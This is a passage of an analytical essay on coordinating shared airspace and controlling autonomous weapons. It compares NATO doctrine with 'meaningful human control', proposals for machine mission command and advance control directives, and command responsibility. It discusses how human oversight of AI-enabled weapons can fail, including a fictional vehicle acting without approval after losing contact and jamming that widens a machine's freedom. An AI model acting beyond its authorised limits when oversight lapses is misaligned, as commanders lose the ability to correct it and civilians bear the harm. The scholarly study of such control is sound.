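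The crew wrongly believed that the cruiser's data link and its identification friend or foe (IFF) system were both working that evening. The link had been down for about three hours, and the IFF had a history of faults. The officer overseeing the battle did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after someone radioed the ship to stop shooting. Faster replanning would have made this worse unless it had also updated the cruiser's information about who was in the air.

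A practical answer is to let software replan freely inside a fixed volume of airspace, but require agreement from the other users before it moves that volume. NATO has a similar method, dynamic procedural control, in which an organisation with a good local picture adjusts times and positions within a zone. This takes many people and a lot of communication, so a headquarters may only be able to sustain it briefly. Software might reduce that burden, but it would have to get each change to everyone affected, including units with broken radios.

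A fixed volume works less well against an enemy that also reacts. *Noul război*, from the Romanian news outlet Mediafax, describes a Lockheed Martin demonstration in which defensive drones formed a three-dimensional barrier and adjusted it as a hostile swarm changed course. The formation held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection. An enemy who learned how the barrier reacted could feint north to open a gap in the south, or draw the drones into the path of friendly artillery. If the attacking swarm also reacted to the barrier, the two could settle into a pattern that neither commander had planned. The defenders would need to decide beforehand whether their drones stop at the edge of their volume or pursue the enemy beyond it.

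Friendly systems can also interfere with each other. If two allied swarms both avoid collisions by climbing, they may repeatedly move into each other's path. An air defence program may also classify a swarm's sudden turn as an attack, much as Patriot's computer misclassified a Tornado in normal descent as a missile. Agreeing on identification and avoidance rules before the operation would help, but allies would also have to tell each other when they updated their software.

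Coalitions struggle to identify aircraft during a large attack even without swarms. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was involved. The early accounts do not establish whether software, a data link or a pilot's judgement was at fault.

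### An independent backup

In AJP-3, NATO advises commanders not to rely completely on technology for engagement space management. Where possible, they should keep an independent backup that can perform a minimum function, and networks should fail gradually enough for users to switch to the backup. This is only advice, and "where possible" allows exceptions. A force could make it a requirement by refusing to use an AI system to coordinate shared airspace without such a backup.

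The backup would have to be truly independent of the main software, because two programs that use the same data link can fail together, and two that use the same classification rules can make the same errors, as the Patriot batteries did. Published routes, fixed time windows and a separate voice radio would provide better protection. They could not do everything the software does, but a backup needs to do less. In the bridge example, its minimum job is to keep the shells, jets and drones apart, even if the jets arrive too late to benefit from the shelling.

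Users also need to know when to switch to a backup procedure. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for a failed IFF, and the cruiser's crew might have been more careful if they had known which of their systems to distrust. An AI system should therefore report when its information is old or missing, and a separate device should check that the system is still reporting.

A backup requires money and practice time. NATO expects forces to exercise their procedures for outages, but a strike group official told the *Gettysburg* investigators that the group had trained together at sea for only two days, with no chance to try again when something failed. NATO also suggests that a reliable, well-protected network can greatly reduce the need for liaison between components. That may save staff, but a headquarters relies partly on liaison officers when the network fails, so a force that removed them because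 its software worked well would weaken its backup.

The requirement should not rule out automation where it is the only defence fast enough to work. A manual backup might be too slow to save anyone from dozens of incoming missiles, but it could still protect friendly aircraft by keeping them out of the area where the automatic system may fire.

### Does tight synchronisation centralise too much?

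The more precisely units depend on each other's timing, the less freedom each has to change its plan. If jets must cross two minutes after the artillery stops, a battery commander who spots a better target cannot shoot at it until someone higher up approves the change and tells everyone else. A plan with many such dependencies makes local initiative dangerous, leaves the whole operation vulnerable to the loss of one headquarters, and is hard to reconcile with mission command.

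A headquarters can set shared limits without directing everything inside them. NATO presumes that forces may use the engagement space freely until a need for control appears. It recommends central planning and direction involving as many participants as necessary, but also tells commanders to delegate authority to the lowest possible level while maintaining oversight. Removing central coordination altogether would be worse than keeping it, as the case of the nearly isolated Patriot battery showed.

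This reply is convincing only if commanders limit what they synchronise. Until now, a lack of staff and time has helped to restrain them, because no headquarters could recalculate every unit's timetable each minute. Software could remove that restraint, and a distant headquarters might then try to manage every movement. The same software could equally let local commanders settle conflicts among themselves. In the bridge example, the joint headquarters needs to fix the two boxes and the times when the artillery fires and the jets cross, but not each drone's path.

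## Doctrinal control compared with meaningful human control

A headquarters can plan, rank, synchronise and deconflict an attack well without anyone considering the specific lorry or building that a weapon hits. Supporters of a rival standard, meaningful human control, think someone must do so. They ask what the people behind each attack knew and did, whereas the five functions concern the whole operation. The two standards often lead to the same conclusion, but they differ over AI because software makes it easier to run a well-organised operation in which nobody looks at each target.

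### Control over individual attacks

The standard of meaningful human control grew partly out of a complaint about doctrine. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. Two years earlier, however, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described how an unmanned aircraft might search an area for a type of target and report what it found to a supervisor. The ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. It thought this would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law and satisfied the rules of engagement, though it expected distinction and proportionality to be particularly hard for a machine to assess.

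Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, starts from that contradiction in its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013). The phrase "meaningful human control" had appeared about a decade earlier in an article on robotic warfare. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), credit Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the international debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a treaty that makes such control compulsory.

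Article 36 listed three requirements and allowed that there might be more:

- Information: the operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why someone or something has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- Action: a person has to start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

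An operator meets all three conditions if they have watched a fuel lorry on video, know why it is on the target list and what is beside it, fire, and answer for the result. If the operator instead presses a button whenever a red square appears on a screen, they take the positive action but lack the required information.

Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over each attack. It accepted that one attack may include several objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. It also argued that setting a mission's limits is not enough. Every autonomous weapon operates within some limits that a person has set, so a standard that required only limits would not exclude any of them.

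Article 36 knew that navies already used automatic guns against incoming missiles. Defenders of these guns argue that the crew keeps control by understanding what the sensors respond to and by restricting where and for how long the guns run. Article 36 objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those restrictions had to be.

Article 36 also objected more fundamentally to the ministry's treatment of proportionality as a difficult problem that artificial intelligence might one day solve. It regards proportionality as a moral judgement with no definite solution. It also argues that the law has authority over war because people who could break it repeatedly choose to comply. On this view, a machine that cannot choose to comply would not add to that practice, even if its attacks happened to be lawful.

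### What "meaningful" leaves open

Governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". It is easy to understand, and diplomats can use it to discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini also mention its "constructive ambiguity", meaning that states that disagree about which weapons to forbid can all endorse it.

Critics of meaningful human control object mainly to this same ambiguity. Merel Ekelhof, who described the F-16 mission on the ICRC's blog, wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She concluded that the concept is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people should do when their weapons are autonomous.

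Supporters reply that the vagueness was deliberate. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, treats "meaningful" as a marker that policymakers still have to define the control they require. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

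Roff and Moyes then partly defined meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate. Someone must act while that information is still current, and it must remain possible to intervene in time. People must also know that they will face consequences. An evaluator could check most of these conditions, for instance by testing whether a munition behaves predictably over snow. How much predictability is enough remains an open question, which Roff and Moyes expected governments to settle politically.

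The word "attack" is harder to define. Roff and Moyes argued that people must apply legal judgement to every attack, at the tactical level, and that orders from an operational or strategic commander cannot substitute for it. But they conceded that the law does not fix how far apart the objects of one attack may be, or how long it may last. Most people would probably call it one attack if ten drones hit ten lorries on one road within a minute, but hitting ten lorries across a province over six hours looks more like ten attacks. Between these extremes, whether the same weapon meets the requirement depends on how someone counts the attacks.

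Their legal argument is also weaker than their conclusion. It relies on the treaty rule on precautions, which binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They plausibly infer that the drafters wanted each attack to be judged individually, but the rule explicitly includes planners, some of whom work well above the tactical level.

Meaningful human control is a vague standard, and a government that endorses it has so far committed itself to very little. The standard's vagueness does not make it useless, though. Commanders apply the word "excessive," which is also vague, whenever they weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

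### The case for judging the whole process

The argument for using doctrine instead runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people decide, over days or months, what a force will attack.
2. The person who releases the weapon can often check very little of what they decided.
3. The law governs the effects of an attack and the precautions people take. It does not require the weapon itself to tell a soldier from a civilian.
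4. People can therefore keep an attack lawful through choices they make before launch.
5. A standard of control should cover those choices wherever people make them.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, provides most of the evidence that the decisions are spread out. Analysts may study one enemy system for months before anyone nominates a target from it. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, though Ekelhof did not vouch for the figure. The choices made before a pilot receives the coordinates can greatly affect the outcome. For example, one analyst might recommend bombing the wrong part of an oil refinery, which could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant, while another might propose shutting the refinery down by non-lethal means.

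Ekelhof's most important point is that software that is not a weapon can influence who ends up on a target list more than any missile's guidance system. One person would have needed 24 years to watch the video American drones recorded in 2008, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what came in. A program can choose which video they see or label a figure in it as a combatant. People who examine only the weapon will miss the program's influence, so she wanted the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting.

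The F-16 pilot who bombs coordinates through thick cloud illustrates how little the last person in the targeting process may be able to check. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, similarly found from its analysis of recent battlefield experience that a narrow focus on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended a "safety net" of good practice in targeting, policy and testing.

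Ekelhof's case has a gap, however. She left out defensive systems because forces do not go through an elaborate targeting process when they defend themselves, yet armed forces have allowed these systems to run automatically for decades. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, there was no board or target list to catch the computer's mistake before the crew made its decision.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the legal question is whether people use a weapon in circumstances where its effects will be lawful. No rule of the law of armed conflict requires the weapon itself to make proportionality calculations. An artillery shell cannot make them, and nobody thinks shells are unlawful for that reason.

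Roorda argued that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. For a rifle, it comes when the sniper pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can redirect in flight, it comes when redirection is no longer feasible. For an aircraft that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them on its own, it comes at launch, possibly long before the aircraft fires.

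The person who lets the process pass that point has to believe that the expected effects will be within legal and operational limits. To judge this, they need to know the present situation, how the weapon works, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the limits are. If the commander is in doubt, planners can shrink the search area, shorten the mission, choose targets that do not resemble anything civilian, collect more intelligence or pick another weapon. If doubt remains, the commander should postpone or cancel the attack.

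Roorda noted that a sophisticated weapon may be able to operate lawfully in more complicated places than a simple one, but commanders may restrict it more because they cannot predict what it will do.

On this view, meaningful human control is redundant because its components are needed to use any weapon lawfully, and procedures like NATO's already put them into practice. Roorda concluded more narrowly that forces may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow similar steps and people keep making the critical decisions. He accepted that the steps do not guarantee lawful conduct.

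Lena Trabucco extends the process in both directions. Her *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2025) summarises three articles on the people who control an autonomous weapon. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and the screen the operator will see. If the data are unrepresentative, the weapon may misidentify the same kind of object every time. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, where, for how long and against which categories of target. Operators guide it, observe it and stop it.

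Trabucco thinks operators have, in some ways, the least control of the three groups. They tire, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it, so a commander's limits on the mission may achieve more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

She includes developers, which shows a weakness in the five functions, since all of them belong to a headquarters. An engineer at a company may have decided what the software will recognise as a tank before planning starts. A doctrinal standard can cover that decision only if someone in the headquarters has to find out what the engineer decided.

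### When a weapon searches among civilians

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider control at the planning stage too permissive. The Dutch government had defended the idea under the name "wider loop", and Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Roorda and Ekelhof alongside the government. The label suits Roorda better than Ekelhof, who warned that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could cause an unacceptable loss of control.

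They accept that planning may be enough when the staff knows in advance which object it wants to destroy. Planning helps much less when a weapon looks for targets of opportunity. If civilians are present, the state has a duty of care to them throughout the attack, but none of its personnel can act on that duty after launch. The ICRC took a similar position in a 2019 statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote.

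The length of a search greatly affects the chance that civilians will enter the area. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a search area at random, on average one every four hours. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/4), which is about 6 per cent for a weapon that searches for 15 minutes and about 78 per cent for one that searches for six hours.

Roorda would answer that the commander should choose the 15-minute search, or none. This is a good answer as long as the commander's estimate holds, but the attack itself can change the traffic. Once the first lorry explodes, families nearby may get into their cars and leave, and the planners' figure, which assumed a calm road, no longer applies. A person watching the area could notice this and call off the weapon, while the planners could only have guessed that it would happen.

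Amoroso and Tamburrini allow the required level of supervision to vary between weapons. They adapted a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and proposed levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions only by international agreement.

| Level | Division of work | When they might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Default |
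| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Only within limits of space and time so tight that a person has in effect chosen the targets |

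The scale measures the last contact between person and weapon, which Ekelhof thinks people overrate. A tired reviewer who picks from a program's list of targets counts as level 2, even if the program has already dropped the better options. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by requiring training, and software whose processing and reasons its users can understand. They admitted in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly failed the software requirement, and held that weapons which fail it are incompatible with meaningful control. Their standard is therefore much stricter than it appears from the table.

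Amoroso and Tamburrini support their case with the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. An early version could work only this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person pick out the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this shows even the users of such weapons have doubts about them. The example supports the other side at least as well, because the air force found the problem by applying its own rules, six years before Article 36 published its paper. It might not have found the problem in a later campaign with looser rules.

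### Doctrine serves the force that writes it

Armed forces write doctrine for their own use, to help them succeed. NATO's targeting doctrine, as Roorda quotes it, is about achieving the commander's objectives "efficiently and effectively", within the limits of law and the rules of engagement.

A force can perform all five functions well in a campaign that is a crime. For example, it might try to make a besieged city surrender by depriving it of food and water. Its staff plans the campaign carefully and issues clear orders. It ranks the bakeries above the pumping stations as targets, times the strikes so that repair crews cannot keep up, and keeps its aircraft out of each other's way.

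Defenders of doctrine can reply that the legal checks in NATO's targeting process would stop an unlawful operation, beginning with the rule that political leaders may not approve target sets that break the law. A focus on success can also protect people, because it treats even a lawful strike as a planning failure if it achieves nothing. U.S. Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns staffs against "blind target servicing", in which they strike one target after another and lose sight of the purpose.

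The reply works for NATO only because NATO has written the law into its procedures. The five functions would still describe a well-run operation without the legal checks, so anyone who uses them as a standard has to add compliance with the law as a separate condition.

The force also assesses its own compliance with doctrine, often in private. In 2013 Article 36 complained that Britain published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. Outsiders who read the doctrine could not check whether anyone had followed it.

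Neither doctrinal control nor meaningful human control can replace the law of armed conflict, because an unlawful strike can satisfy either standard. For example, an officer who knows that a building is a working bakery, orders the strike, presses the button and later stands trial has met the requirements of meaningful human control for information, action and accountability. Roorda avoids this problem by interpreting meaningful human control as control that leads to lawful force, but this adds the law to the definition.

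### Who answers for a shared decision

If many people share control, each of them can blame someone else. Suppose a developer trained a munition's software mostly on summer images, and a commander sent the munition into an area where snow had just fallen. The operator saw a confidence score of 92 per cent and did not intervene, and the munition hit a school bus. All three people may have acted reasonably given what they knew.

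Amoroso and Tamburrini call this an accountability gap. A criminal conviction requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, and it may turn out that nobody had one. Roorda replied that the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, and that reformers should concentrate on criminal law, the jurisdiction of tribunals and transparency. Roorda is right that the problem arises elsewhere, but autonomous weapons could still make it more common.

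NATO's rule that commanders keep responsibility when they delegate authority is a better reply. Under it, one person is responsible, however many others took part. But Roff and Moyes point out that commanders are criminally responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes only if they had "effective control" over them. They suggest using the existing rules on command to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons, as long as courts treat the weapons as tools. Even then, a commander who could not have foreseen the munition's error might be answerable within the force but not criminally liable.

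Trabucco's proposal is the most practical. She wants states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Suppose one named officer had to check that the training data suited the season, another had to approve the search area and a third had to supervise the flight. Investigators of the bus attack would then know whom to question and about what. Even if they found nobody guilty, they could tell whether the mistake was unavoidable or somebody had skipped a check. Several people can share control and still be held accountable if the force writes down beforehand who does what, and armed forces are well placed to do this because they already have orders and staff lists.

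### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has avoided the word "control". Since 2012 Pentagon policy has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the United States told other governments at the UN talks that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of human judgment suits every context, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini.

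In the American wording, "judgment" can cover decisions that people make before launch, where doctrine places most human decisions. A commander can use judgment in deciding to fire a missile that nobody can recall, but it is odd to say that anyone controls the missile once it is in the air. "Appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to vary. A ship's crew under missile attack may need only to supervise its guns, while a search for vehicles near a town calls for much more. The wording also fits the US government's view that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons, so no new legal standard is necessary.

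The disadvantage of the American formula is that it sets no minimum level of human judgement. A government could decide that almost none was appropriate for a particular weapon and still comply. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level of control for all weapons, but they would require other states to agree to each relaxation, which the American formula does not.

Britain adopted similar language in 2022, when it ruled out weapons that find, choose and strike their targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the government's admission that there is a limit, but complained that it had not defined that limit in any detail. Critics make much the same complaint about the word "meaningful".

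### The freedom not to attack

Most of these arguments assume that the danger is an unlawful attack. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) instead imagine autonomous weapons that follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, and argue that people should still be able to intervene while a weapon is engaging a target.

The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Shany and Shereshevsky illustrate this with a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't feel like it. An autonomous weapon that recognised the man as a combatant would have fired, and would fire at every other combatant it found, so rules drafted as permissions would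 work like instructions to kill.

One objection is that soldiers, unlike machines, also act out of fear, anger and cruelty. Shany and Shereshevsky accept this, so they base their argument on choice instead of compassion. As long as a person decides, they argue, the outcome is open and the man on the trench has some reason to hope. They think this openness is part of human dignity.

They accept that a large reduction in suffering from a weapon might outweigh their argument, and that engineers might one day build weapons that sometimes hold back, though they see few signs that states plan to. Much of modern war also poses a problem for their view, because a gunner who fires at coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people under fire. The gunner can still refuse to fire, but has no particular reason to.

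Doctrine does leave room for restraint, mostly at a higher level. For example, NATO planners may set a limit on an enemy army's losses. But this restraint applies to a whole category and serves a military purpose, whereas Orwell spared one man for no military reason. A headquarters that lost this kind of mercy would plan, direct and synchronise just as well as before, so assessing it by the five functions would not reveal the loss.

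Shany and Shereshevsky distinguish sharply between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, because with decision support a person still makes the choice. Ekelhof is concerned that this person may be free to refuse every target on the screen but not know what the software left off it.

### One attack under both standards

Suppose an armoured column has stopped to wait for fuel, and the joint commander wants to keep it there. At 02:00 the air component launches six loitering munitions to search 100 square kilometres for three hours and destroy any military fuel lorry they find. The staff has validated this type of target, put it at the top of the target list, reserved the airspace and warned the artillery. By 03:30 the munitions have destroyed four of the column's lorries. Then a civilian tanker enters the area with heating oil for a hospital. From above it looks like the military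 lorries, and a munition destroys it.

Someone who checked the five functions might find little wrong. A strict reviewer could say that three hours was too long, but the plan was coherent, the priority made sense and no friendly forces were in danger. Someone who applied Article 36's requirements would find that nobody had considered that tanker and its surroundings, because one human act at 02:00 had to cover five strikes over an hour and a half.

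Now suppose the force changes its procedure. Operators watch each lorry on video, know why the software proposed it, have time to think and answer for what they do. They recognise the hospital's tanker and let it pass. At 04:05 an operator in the air component destroys a military lorry on the northern road. At 04:10 an operator in the land component destroys another on the southern road. Both strikes are lawful, and both operators are well informed. But the burning wrecks block the two roads that a friendly brigade needs for its advance at 05:00.

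Both attacks pass the test of meaningful human control when judged separately. A check of synchronisation and deconfliction would show that nobody had compared them. A check of prioritisation might also show that the software had ranked the single depot where all the lorries filled up too low for either operator to see. The depot was in empty country, and the force could have destroyed it with less danger to civilians.

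## Whether a machine can take a subordinate's place

Military doctrine assumes that a person receives each order. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge can work out why it matters, change the method if the plan fails, and stand trial for deliberately shelling the village beside it. A drone or a software agent may do some of this, but not all. Whether it can take the lieutenant's place depends on which of these abilities the five functions and the law require.

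### Mission command

Mission command lets subordinates choose their methods because they often see the fight better than their commander does. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. An earlier edition of *ADP 6-0*, the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, describes commanders using mission orders "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". An article on a U.S. Air Force website lists the revised edition's seven principles: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

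A mission order states the result and leaves out the method. Disciplined initiative is the duty to act without waiting for new orders when the plan no longer fits, while staying within the commander's intent. Risk acceptance means weighing the danger of acting against the danger of doing nothing. Commanders and subordinates have to trust each other, since subordinates take few risks for a commander who might disown them afterwards.

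Armies don't always practice mission command as intended. General Stephen Townsend, who oversaw the U.S. Army's training and doctrine, admitted that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere". Army leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had left junior leaders few chances to lead. It is therefore fairer to compare machines with real subordinates, some of whom have had little practice using initiative.

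### What each function needs from a subordinate

Deconfliction and synchronisation require the least understanding from a subordinate. Artillery can fire safely past a drone that stays in its assigned airspace, even if the drone has no model of why it is there.

Planning requires accurate reports of what the subordinate can do, and a machine may report its fuel and range more precisely than a tired crew. But planners also benefit from a subordinate who objects that the plan won't work. For prioritisation, a subordinate has to do little more than follow a ranked list, unless two tasks conflict in a way the list does not cover.

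Direction requires the most from its recipient. An order has to remain useful after the situation has changed and the radio has failed, so the recipient needs some grasp of the order's purpose.

None of the five functions requires a subordinate who can be held accountable. A headquarters could synchronise a thousand machines perfectly and still have nobody to put on trial after a massacre. Accountability is a requirement of law and military discipline, so a machine could satisfy all five functions and still be unfit to replace a soldier.

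### Six principles applied to machines

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armies should replace meaningful human control with a standard based on mission command, under which a machine would act on its own within a human commander's intent. They say constant supervision slows the machine and gives the enemy a radio link to jam, and note that armies already assign responsibility through command.

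Hepworth and colleagues compared the principles published by NATO and by the Australian, American, British, New Zealand and Canadian armies. No principle appeared on all six lists, so they analysed six of the most common. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker had already judged how well each applied to machines. Hepworth and colleagues wrote a fictional mission and used it to revise his judgments.

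| Principle | Bunker's verdict | Revised verdict | Reason for the revised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | The machine can hold a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent gives the machine goals and constraints |
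| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | An order can specify a result without a method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | The machine can combine known actions to solve a local problem |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | The machine can calculate and compare risks |

Four verdicts improved, partly because the principles now require less. A working model of the mission may be all the understanding a vehicle needs to follow a route, but Bunker's doubts extended to moral situations, which such a model may not cover. Hepworth and colleagues themselves note that researchers measure shared understanding only on the human side, often with questionnaires, and have not defined it for the machine. The verdict on risk is also generous, because a machine can calculate a risk but has nothing to lose by accepting it.

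### An evacuation vehicle loses contact

In the fictional mission, a soldier needs surgery and enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away. The commander entrusts the casualty to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. If a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

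On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and a good human driver would probably have done the same. But the order only required the vehicle to notify the commander. It did not specify whether to wait for an answer or what to do if none came. Hepworth and colleagues invented the mission and its good outcome, so it illustrates their proposal but does not show that a real machine would choose well. The same fallback would also be dangerous in an armed vehicle, because an enemy could give the vehicle more freedom to act by jamming its radio.

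The proposed model is "human command, AI-supported control". The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the conditions for asking permission, and a certified machine works out the rest. It may also delegate parts of the task to other machines. Robots would hold something like a rank, to show what they are fit to do and where they belong in the flow of information. The model also requires more capable autonomy, ethical design and extensive two-way communication. The need for communication is a difficulty for a model whose claimed advantage is that it works when communications fail, although much of the communication could take place before the mission.

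### Binding directives written in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had used the same title for a stricter proposal. She argues that people cannot keep up with a cyber defence that reacts faster than they can think, or stay alert while an undersea drone does almost nothing for long periods, and that they struggle to follow many machines at once. She therefore proposes that commanders make their decisions beforehand, in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

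The commander has to make these decisions freely, with full information and the necessary skills. The commander must therefore practise with the system in simulation, alongside lawyers and technical experts. Engineers slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones until a person can follow them. The commander also needs to be good at reasoning about probabilities, because a vehicle's software may report 95 per cent confidence that it has detected an enemy lorry when the enemy has put up cardboard wheels to fool it. The commander must also decide when not to act, for example whether an autonomous vessel should stay hidden or reveal its position to help people stranded at sea.

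The finished directive describes the system, the missions and conditions it covers, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from those the commander authorised. The system must compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, choose only authorised actions, and hand over a record when it regains contact. Devitt suggests that senior commanders should understand the directive for each system under them and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

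The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. Her reply is plausible for two of her examples, a robot that searches a collapsed mine and a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but less so for a weapon in a crowded city. Also, unlike a patient, a commander signs for what may happen to other people.

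A directive also lacks much of the flexibility that makes mission command useful. Devitt expects it to list many more options and branches than an order to a human unit would, yet she cites the battle of Goose Green in 1982, where a detailed plan with fixed phases nearly led British forces to disaster. The rigidity may still be worth it for a machine, because someone can read the directive before launch and object to it.

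### A tool that extends its user's will

A weapon may not need to resemble a subordinate. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that machines carry out processes and never really decide anything, so they can extend a person's will even when nobody is watching them. Someone who sets an office thermostat controls the temperature. A smarter thermostat might cool the room because it senses that its owner is wearing a thick sweater, even though a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold air dangerous. The owner was still in control but forgot about the colleague.

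Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons. A grenade cannot distinguish between people inside a building, so the soldier has to consider who is there before throwing it. An anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration can distinguish a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer. A commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out, and can also require consistent readings from several sensors before it attacks. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander controlled the weapon but not the outcome, as with most weapons.

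Wood requires users to understand the system, and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. He is more suspicious of decision-support systems, because automation bias can lead people to defer to them. An unwatched weapon may therefore be under better control than a list of targets that a person approves one by one. Shany and Shereshevsky draw nearly the opposite distinction, and are content as long as a person makes the final choice.

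This account makes control easy to achieve. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. Control in this sense helps identify who is responsible, but does little to show whether the weapon should have been fired. The grenade is also an imperfect comparison, since it explodes within seconds while an autonomous weapon may search for hours. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with time and distance, but does not say when they stop being enough.

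### The enemy surrenders after launch

Suppose a commander launches such an anti-tank weapon at 22:00 to keep an enemy battalion from reaching a river. The weapon will search ten kilometres of road until 04:00. At 01:00 the battalion surrenders, and its crews drive their tanks along that road to an assembly point with their hatches open. Jamming has cut the weapon's link. Its sensors detect the targets the commander set, but the law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered.

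A human lieutenant on the spot would probably notice the open hatches and hold fire. A machine that took the lieutenant's place under the mission-command model would also have to recognise the surrender and infer that the battalion no longer threatened the river. Describing the commander's intent to the machine would not help if its sensors could not distinguish a surrendering tank from an attacking one.

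A clause about surrender in an advance directive would be equally useless to this weapon, but a clause telling it to stop attacking after ten minutes without contact would work because following it requires no understanding. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer, recommends this kind of instruction for missions that legally require human supervision. Miller adds that if a weapon cannot accept such instructions, commanders should plan for a jammed area as though the weapon were fully autonomous.

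The instruction has a military disadvantage. An enemy that has not surrendered could protect its tanks by jamming the link, and infantry who were relying on the weapon might have to face the tanks alone. Other units therefore need to know in advance when the weapon might stop.

On Wood's account, the weapon would still be extending the commander's will as it was at 22:00, but by 01:00 the commander wants the opposite. Roorda recommends a shorter search in case of doubt, but that would only reduce the time in which this can happen.

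For most weapons, it is safer to let the machine do less than its orders allow than to let it do more. But stopping can kill people, for example if an air defence system shuts down during a missile attack or a driverless ambulance waits beside a fallen tree. Before each mission, the commander has to decide whether doing too little or too much would be worse.

### What a commander answers for

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even if they did not order them. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) traces the doctrine, which has three elements, through a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and the statutes of the international courts.

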